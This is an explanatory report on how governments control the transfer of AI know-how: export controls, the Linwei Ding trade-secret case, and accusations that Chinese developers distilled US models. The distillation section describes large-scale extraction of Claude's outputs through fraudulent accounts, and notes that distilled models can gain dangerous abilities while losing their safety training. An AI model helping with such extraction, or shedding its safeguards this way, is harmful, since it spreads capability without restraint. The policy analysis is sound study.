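# AI technology transfer: how governments control the flow of AI know-how to allies and rivals

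## What AI know-how is and how it crosses borders

Technology transfer is the movement of the ability to make or use a technology from one organisation or country to another, whether lawful or not. It includes selling a factory design, licensing a patent, a doctoral student taking new skills home and stealing a blueprint. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of what moves is know-how, the knowledge needed to build or run AI systems. Some of it is written down as code, designs and training instructions, and some is tacit, meaning skill that people have but could not fully write down. Governments also restrict the advanced chips on which AI runs, but chips have to be physically shipped, whereas know-how can leave a country in an email or in someone's memory.

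A small number of firms in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, which are among the most capable models at a given time (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). Other countries, including US allies, depend on those firms to varying degrees, so a US rule aimed at a rival can easily affect allies too.

Much of governments' concern about AI know-how is military. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software, for example, can also find them in an air-defence network. Governments also treat a lead in AI as an economic asset, and competitors can copy the work for far less than it cost to develop. A third concern is that criminals or terrorists who obtain a capable model could misuse it without a state's support. Governments' aims can conflict. Strict controls reduce US companies' foreign revenue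 and strain alliances, while loose ones may help adversaries arm. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) treats this trade-off as central to the law.

### What there is to transfer

Published ideas cross borders most easily. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, comes from a paper that Google researchers put online in 2017, where anyone could read it. Anyone can copy a published idea for free, and nobody can withdraw it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the narrowing of the performance gap between US and Chinese systems, from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, as a sign that AI capabilities spread quickly whatever governments do. The figure doesn't show how much Chinese laboratories learned from others' work and how much they worked out for themselves, so it is stronger evidence that leads are short than that transfer shortens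 them.

AI research papers tend to leave out code and training recipes. A recipe records which data went into a model, in what proportions and order, with what settings, and which attempts failed. Both are stored in ordinary files that can be copied in seconds. A court can order a thief to return or delete the files, which has some value, but it cannot make anyone forget what they have read.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model and determine how it responds to what a user types. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. They are expensive to produce but easy to carry. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fit on an external hard drive at one byte each. Anyone with a copy can run the model, given enough chips, and can also alter it. The copy does not include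 the method used to train the model, so it transfers the ability to use the model much more fully than the ability to build the next one.

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, making them open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is no way to roll back every existing copy, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer monitor the model's use from a central point. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints to trace models derived from the original, though these are harder to maintain once the weights are public. An unintended release has the same effect. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

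How much this gives away depends on how good the open models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading open models, whose most important suppliers include Chinese developers, less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap can be wider on particular dangerous skills. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American government test in July 2026, the open model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of software break-in on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on about twenty.

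Access to a running model is the only form of transfer that a developer can reverse. When someone uses a model through a website or a programming interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access. In June 2026 the US government required the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski take the episode as proof that access can disappear in days, even for allies. The developer cannot take back answers that users have already saved, and a rival can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.

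Tacit skill is slow to copy because an engineer learns to sense when a training run is going wrong by sitting through many of them, and a newcomer usually has to work alongside that engineer to pick it up. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) describes AI expertise as often embedded in individual workers who gained it in high-capability workplaces, which makes their moves between firms a potentially powerful way for it to spread. The paper cites a 2014 estimate by Tambe and Hitt that firms hiring experienced IT workers from IT-intensive employers can gain productivity worth 20 to 30 per cent of the returns those employers earn on their own IT investment. The estimate covers ordinary IT, so it is at best a rough guide to AI, but it suggests why a company might pay a great deal for one person. A government cannot take the skill back after someone moves, so it can only try to stop people from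 moving or from working for certain employers.

### The channels

These channels overlap. A company that buys another gets its staff, code and weights in one transaction, and a foreign government that wants files may start by getting someone hired. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states are seeking US AI technology by recruiting insiders and by placing people in remote jobs under false pretences. Lawful hiring also transfers know-how, because firms gain technical knowledge by recruiting from employers who have it, which economists call "learning by hiring". *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews this research and notes that restrictions on mobility materially affect how much outside knowledge a firm can absorb. Limits on hiring can therefore reduce the transfer of know-how, at least between companies, but they burden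 workers as well as firms.

| Channel | What mainly moves | Legal tool aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, by insiders or hackers | Code, recipes, weights | Trade-secret and computer-crime law |
| Hiring | Tacit skill | Deemed-export licences, where the work involves controlled technology; trade-secret law, where the recruit brings confidential information |
| Joint research | Ideas, methods, skill | The Entity List, a US list of restricted foreign organisations; conditions on public research grants |
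| Investment and acquisition | Staff, code and weights together, or advice and contacts | Screening of foreign buyers (inbound) and limits on a country's own investors (outbound) |
| Use of a model | Answers, and what a rival can learn from them | Export licences for access; the developer's terms of use |
| Open release | Weights, often with some code | Very little, since US export law mostly exempts what is public |

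### Export control and its exemptions

An export control is a law requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can be sent to certain countries or people, or put to certain uses. In the United States, the State Department handles weapons, the Treasury handles sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations.

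*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts the export controls most relevant to AI by what triggers the need for a licence. An export may need a licence because the item is on the Commerce Control List, or because of who will receive it or how they intend to use it, such as in a nuclear weapons programme. Help that an American gives abroad may also need a licence, even when no American product is involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first added model weights to the list in January 2025, in a rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the framework, and BIS was still preparing a replacement in July 2026, according to a headline in *The Week of July 13, 2026*, a science-policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics.

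The government deliberately left a large gap in these controls. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, the regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restriction. Posting it on an open website is enough. The rule has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that machines use to make gun parts, but none for AI. A company may therefore need a licence to send model weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to post the same file publicly online. Cremean observes that existing controls on AI software reach only certain closed-weight systems, and expects broader controls to be largely ineffective.

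Fundamental research has its own exemption from export controls. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The exemption covers a project's results, but not controlled technology that someone brings in to carry out the project. If the institution decides to keep a result to itself, the exemption lapses and the result can become subject to control. A university group that intends to publish is therefore mostly free of export law, but a company laboratory that keeps its best methods secret is not, and a good deal of frontier AI work is now done in such laboratories.

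The policy behind the exemption goes back to the Reagan administration. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, of how the Soviet Union acquired American technology. It found that a great deal had leaked, but that universities and open scientific communication were a minor source. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually cited as NSDD-189, then established that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required controls on federally funded work, the government was to classify it, ideally before awarding the grant. Unclassified work was to stay unrestricted unless a statute provided otherwise.

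The Defense Department reaffirmed its commitment to the directive in 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities. But the directive also warned that closer ties between government, universities and industry might make leakage a bigger problem, and in AI those ties are now very close. Agencies that want tighter limits have also used grant conditions, which restrict what they fund without making the research illegal. The National Science Foundation announced in July 2026 that it would bar the use of its money for research with foreign entities that other agencies have flagged as security risks. The plan is due to take effect in fiscal year 2027, according to AIP.

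### The foreign engineer in the next office

Knowledge can reach a foreigner without leaving the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

Suppose a company in California has design documents that it would need a licence to send to China, and one of its engineers is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. If a colleague shows the engineer the documents on a shared screen or explains them over lunch, the law treats that as an export to China. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, lists visual inspection, conversation and some hands-on training among the ways such a release can happen. The company must either get a licence first or keep the engineer away from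 that part of the work.

Small changes to the facts can remove the licence requirement. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that no licence is needed if the engineer holds a green card, has become a US citizen or has protected status, for instance as a refugee. If the engineer was born in China but is now a Canadian citizen living in California on a visa, the law treats the release as an export to Canada. The engineer can also run the finished program without a licence, because the rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that machines execute. Documents that describe something already published don't need a licence either.

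The rule covers only controlled technology, and much of what makes an AI engineer valuable, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, is not on any control list.

### The Entity List and investment screening

The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign organisations to which US-controlled items may not be sent without a licence. It includes Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and many other Chinese firms and institutions. The regulations do not cover published information, even when the recipient is on the list, and BIS has confirmed that collaboration confined to fundamental research is not subject to the list's licensing requirements. A professor in Boston can therefore write an openly published paper with a colleague at a listed Chinese university, but may need a licence to send that colleague controlled software for the work.

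Companies can also set up subsidiaries faster than officials can list them. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, but that November it suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, so for now a subsidiary that is not itself listed can escape restrictions that bind its parent. US allies mostly lack an equally strong tool. CSIS found that the European Union has no counterpart to the list and must rely on sanctions instead. China added a similar tool to its export rules in October 2024.

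A foreign buyer can also acquire know-how by buying the company that holds it. Governments try to prevent this through inbound investment screening, in which they review foreign purchases of, or stakes in, domestic companies and can block them or attach conditions. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. Even a minority stake can matter if it comes with a board seat or a right to see technical plans.

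Outbound investment screening covers investments that a country's own citizens and companies make in firms abroad. China has plenty of capital, so the main worry is usually the help that comes with the money. An experienced American investor also brings advice, introductions to customers and recruits, and a reputation that attracts other backers. The US Treasury's rules on such investments took effect on 2 January 2025 and cover AI among other technologies.

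### Trade secrets and the skill that belongs to the worker

Most AI know-how is not on any control list, and trade-secret law protects it day to day. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential. Training recipes, unpublished code and closed weights qualify if the company guards them. In the United States, the owner can sue whoever takes them, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, with heavier penalties for theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

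Trade-secret protection does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. If it did, nobody could change jobs within a trade they had spent years learning. An engineer who leaves with the file of settings for a training run has taken a secret, but the law does not treat the ability to spot bad settings as one, even though a new employer may value that ability more than the file. Things the engineer remembers but never wrote down fall into a wide grey area between the two. Federal law leans towards the worker here. A judge hearing a civil trade-secret case under the 2016 statute may not bar someone from taking a new job, and may set conditions on it only where there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

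This is why governments struggle to stop know-how from spreading through hiring. The law can restrict the transfer of files and listed technology, but workers' skills are their own.

### Two earlier attempts to control knowledge

Western governments have tried to restrict the spread of technology before. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, made decisions by unanimous consent and had a staff of 14 in the 1980s. Members disagreed over which goods to control, and European governments suspected the United States of using the controls to hold back competitors. Companies also broke the rules. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight milling machines for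 propellers, which US officials believed made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. Spying did even more damage. A 1982 CIA report attributed about 70 per cent of the militarily useful Western technology that the Soviet Union obtained to its intelligence services, which is consistent with the Corson study's conclusion that open science was a minor source of the losses.

CoCom disbanded in 1994, after its main target had ceased to exist. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is looser because members cannot veto one another's exports and its founding document forbids directing it against any state or group of states. Russia is a member, and adding an item to the control list requires unanimity. Adding one can take up to three years, according to CSIS, which is a very long time in AI. The United States has therefore made most of its recent AI controls alone and then pressed allies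 to follow.

The other precedent is encryption, which is closer to AI because the controls applied to software. The US government had classed encryption as a munition since 1954. This worked while armies were almost the only customers. Then in 1991 Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread over the internet, and soon afterwards online shopping meant that every web browser needed strong encryption. Netscape had to give foreign customers a browser with deliberately weakened encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after officials told him to register as an arms dealer before he could publish his code. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and in 2000 the department lifted most controls on publicly available source code. That same year, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger,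 a federal appeals court held that the constitutional guarantee of free speech protects source code. Some controls survive, including the encryption exception in today's rule on published software.

The encryption story is a good guide to open-weight models but not to closed ones. One person could write an encryption program and any home computer could run it, so after a single upload governments could do little to stop it from spreading. Training a frontier model takes a company with an enormous number of chips, and as long as that company keeps the weights on its own machines, a government can still require a license to export them.

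## A Google engineer who copied AI files: the Linwei Ding case

Companies can lose confidential files to employees who have permission to open them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while planning a new career with start-ups in China. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge set aside the espionage convictions that August, leaving only the theft convictions.

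### From the first upload to the arrest

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked in chip design for two US firms before Google hired him in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about their hardware. The business magazine The Wire China reported that he was close to getting a green card by 2020. A green card would have exempted him from the deemed-export rule.

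Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in 2020. In spring 2022 the recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that wanted a chief technology officer. They spoke in May, and Ding made his first upload on 21 May. In June Rongshu offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock.

He kept copying until the following spring. Accounts of how much he took vary because they count different things. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed 105 of the documents, and about 2,400 of the pages, contained trade secrets.

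In August 2022 the Rongshu chairman asked Ding to tell his staff about Google's internal document library, and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that "knowledge is not" once someone has left the job. Trade-secret law makes a similar distinction between files and skill. But Ding still worked at Google, and by then he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

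Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, without telling Google about either company. Zhisuan planned to sell software that makes thousands of AI chips work as one supercomputer. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, took a seven per cent stake, and in November Ding pitched the company to investors in Beijing. A company document from that month described Google's system and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, one of the schemes China uses to recruit researchers from abroad. He wrote that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

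Google's security staff noticed a much smaller upload, of 66 files, that same month. When an investigator questioned him by video call, Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case. About three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing pitch. Google searched Ding's older activity only after this tip, and found the uploads that had begun nineteen months before. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and arrested him on 6 March.

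### What the files could and could not give a competitor

The seven categories of trade secret in the indictment cover the hardware and software Google uses to train its AI models, but none covers a model itself. Some include specifications for Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and designs for the machines that hold TPUs and the graphics chips (GPUs) that Google buys from another company. Others cover the software that divides work among thousands of chips and a custom network card that moves data quickly between them.

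This is valuable know-how. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split the training across thousands, and poor coordination can leave expensive chips idle. A competitor with Google's design documents could see which arrangements Google settled on and avoid some of its earlier mistakes. The competitor would still need chips, its own data and training recipes, a great deal of new or adapted software, and engineers who could get the whole system running.

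Steve Novak, an expert witness, told the jury it was "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. The defence called him, so his opinion deserves some caution, but people with no stake in the trial had raised similar doubts. One prospective employer in China worried that Google's systems were so particular to Google that its engineers might struggle elsewhere. In April 2023, when Ding had copied nearly all the documents, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down a pitch from him and the Rongshu chairman because too many technical points were missing. Ding may have been holding details back, but even with the files he had evidently not convinced the firm that he could build a supercomputer.

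There is also little sign that the files reached anyone else. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them or opened them after uploading them. MLex, a legal news service, reported that defence lawyers later cited the judge's finding that he never used them to build a product. The trial evidence that came closest to showing a transfer was a demonstration video that Ding shared with MiraclePlus. Prosecutors said it showed him explaining technology that Google had built.

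### Theft and economic espionage

Both offences in Ding's case come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that he knowingly took them, intending to benefit someone other than their owner and knowing or intending that the owner would be harmed. The beneficiary could be foreign or domestic. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he took the secrets intending or knowing that a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one, would benefit. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count of theft and fifteen for each count of espionage.

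Ding argued before trial that the charge of economic espionage could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that the law also covers any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. In China, that could include many of the customers a young AI company would want, such as state-owned firms and public universities.

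Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Judge Chhabria let the espionage counts go to trial. At a hearing that April, though, he said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to the summary in Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

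### Why the judge set aside the espionage convictions

After an 11-day trial, the jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, published the next day, quoted an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The espionage conviction no longer stands, but accounts that rely on that announcement still present it as if it does.

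Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Timing was a problem for the espionage counts, which all covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023, while most of the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from the following autumn and winter. In November 2023 he met with a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials from a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing. He applied to the talent programme a month later.

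Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese government from the start. They also argued that his December 2023 download of the files to his own laptop was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria was unconvinced at a post-trial hearing. He thought the theft was complete by April, and said prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was a separate theft.

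On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that nothing at trial had shown that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding had intended to give it any secrets. At most, the judge wrote, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

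A thief may still be guilty of economic espionage without working for Beijing. Before the trial, Chhabria had accepted that plans to serve public universities and local governments could support the charge, PYMNTS reported. Prosecutors had trouble proving that Ding had such plans while he was copying. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" to the jury about the December download. It may have been harder than that, since the judge doubted whether the download was a new crime at all. Still, some of the failure came from how the government argued its case rather than from the statute.

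The problem is likely to come up again, though, because an employee may well copy files first and look for customers later, and the espionage offence fits that sequence badly. A disorganised thief also leaves unclear evidence of what the theft was for, and Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, note that ineptitude can undermine proof of state benefit.

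### A sentence of less than a year

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. One of these figures probably has a missing or extra zero.

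The defence had asked for a sentencing range of zero to six months, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Trade-secret theft can bring a much longer sentence without an espionage conviction. Gong, another California engineer, received nearly four years for stealing technology from a US military contractor, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors in that case described a long pattern of theft to benefit China's armed forces, and nothing close to that was proved about Ding.

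The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft convictions.

### What prosecution can do about insider theft

Criminal law did very little to keep Google's files inside Google. Ding copied files for almost a year, then kept them for several more months, before anyone who could stop him knew. The first line of defence was Google's own monitoring, but detecting a theft meant finding it among about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Google did not detect his until the tip arrived.

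The FBI used a search warrant to seize Ding's devices a day before his flight, and later searched his online accounts. If he had left with the files, the government would have had little hope of trying him, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. The search therefore probably did more to limit the transfer than the conviction two years later, although other copies could still exist. An engineer considering a similar theft might not find eleven or twelve months in prison very frightening, but might fear losing a career and the right to live in the United States.

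A company can more easily take legal action over copied files when the engineer's new employer is also in the US. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A federal judge soon temporarily barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI as well. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. Still, xAI could take OpenAI to court, ask for its documents and seek an order against it. Google would find this much harder with a start-up in Shanghai, and a US judgment would be difficult to enforce there.

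In February 2026 the Trump administration used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 for the first time. The law allows sanctions on foreign companies that knowingly take part in, benefit from or significantly support serious theft of US trade secrets. *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, a guide from the law firm Foley, explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit from a theft are overseas. To impose these sanctions, officials do not have to convince a jury or show that a foreign government gained anything.

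On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions freeze any assets the five have within US jurisdiction and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The department sanctioned MiraclePlus, an incubator, for funding Zhisuan, and did not establish that MiraclePlus had taken any Google files itself. The sanctions may well hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees and one part-time employee besides Ding when he pitched it in Beijing. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", denied that China's progress in AI owed anything to stolen secrets, and promised unspecified countermeasures.

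## Chinese developers accused of copying US models through their outputs

Distillation is training one AI model on another's answers, which lets a competitor learn from a model without taking any files from the company that built it. Since February 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and later the US government, have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. There is good evidence that it happened, but far less evidence about how much it helped.

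### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. Its engineers write tens of thousands of repair tasks, or have a model write them, then send each task to the teacher and save the reply, ideally with the reasoning that led to it. They throw out the bad replies, which is fairly easy in programming because they can run the code and see whether it works, and train the student on the rest. The student predicts the teacher's reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to tackle new repair tasks much as the teacher would.

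A strong teacher model can also help by providing tasks and grading another model's attempts, rather than supplying answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning requires both tasks and grades, because the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well.

Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In that version, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. A teacher might label a photograph of a cat as 90 per cent "cat", nine per cent "fox" and almost zero "lorry", so the student learns that cats look more like foxes than lorries. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that a company distilling its own model can use these probabilities and even the model's inner activity. An outside customer usually gets only the finished text, so a company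 copying a rival's model has less information to train on.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models in their research, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Some developers of open models permit distillation in their licences. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model, against its terms of service, to compete with it.

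### What a student can and cannot learn

Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model, because it does not give the copying company the original's weights, design or training recipe. Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told senators that distillation can only be part of a larger training process. A company still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own to start from.

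Copying works best for behaviour that shows in the answers, such as how to break a long task into steps, when to call a search tool or how to check a result. Written reasoning is especially useful because the student model can imitate the method as well as the conclusion. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of its Claude models' reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

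Safeguards carry over poorly in distillation. A company collecting answers about programming has little reason to collect refusals to help with biological weapons, so the model it trains may gain ability without the restraint. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilled models could gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the training exchanges hardly touched on either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites academic as well as industry research suggesting, more generally, that distillation can weaken a model's safety training.

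### The disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

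MiniMax concentrated on Claude's programming and tool use. Moonshot sought those too, along with image recognition and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which is useful for reinforcement learning, and to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. It also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past censors. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

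Anthropic said it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, writing that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". Google reported similar attempts on Gemini. Just Security traces the suspicions to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

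In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, had extracted about 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also named the Beijing developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, and the phone maker Xiaomi.

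Some of these exchanges began with ordinary customers in China and elsewhere. Anthropic found that, over ten days, Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One request contained surveillance footage that a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had meant to give to a Chinese model.

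### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

The raw totals are hard to judge without knowing how much text developers train on. Toner describes frontier training sets as including "multi-trillion-word" collections. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) and a full training set contains 10 trillion tokens, Anthropic's February total of 16 million exchanges comes to 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 per cent of the training set. The table applies the same assumptions to each developer.

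| Developer and reporting period | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Share of a 10-trillion-token training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, February disclosure | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.26% |
| Moonshot, February disclosure | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.07% |
| DeepSeek, February disclosure | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.003% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 3% |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.5% |
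| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.2% |
| Z.AI, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.07% |

The 2,000-token assumption could be several times too low, since a long programming session can run to tens of thousands of tokens. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the February total would be 1.6 per cent of the training set and Alibaba's would be 15 per cent. But many exchanges never became training examples. Z.AI, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

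Developers train a model in two main stages. During pre-training, it acquires general knowledge of language and the world from trillions of tokens of text. During post-training, it learns to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. A much smaller number of good examples can make a large difference in post-training. The numbers of exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 were far too small to replace pre-training, but large enough to matter a great deal in post-training. In January 2025, DeepSeek published several small models that had become much better at mathematics and programming after it trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. MiniMax and Moonshot had each collected several times that many exchanges by the time of Anthropic's report. DeepSeek had collected only 150,000, although even a one-token grade can be useful to a developer.

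### Warnings, a bill and a listing that did not happen

The government responded publicly in April. On the 22nd the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of campaigns that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message. China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

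Kratsios promised in the memo to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate and work with them on better defences. The help with coordination could be useful. Developers could warn one another about fraudulent accounts, but their lawyers worry that sharing information with competitors might breach antitrust law. On penalties, he committed the administration only to "explore a range of measures". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

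The House bill would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that officials would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted American models' abilities, and would then publish a list of them. The Commerce Department and other agencies would vote on whether to add those companies to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. After the committee vote, the bill still needed approval from the full House and the Senate, and the president's signature.

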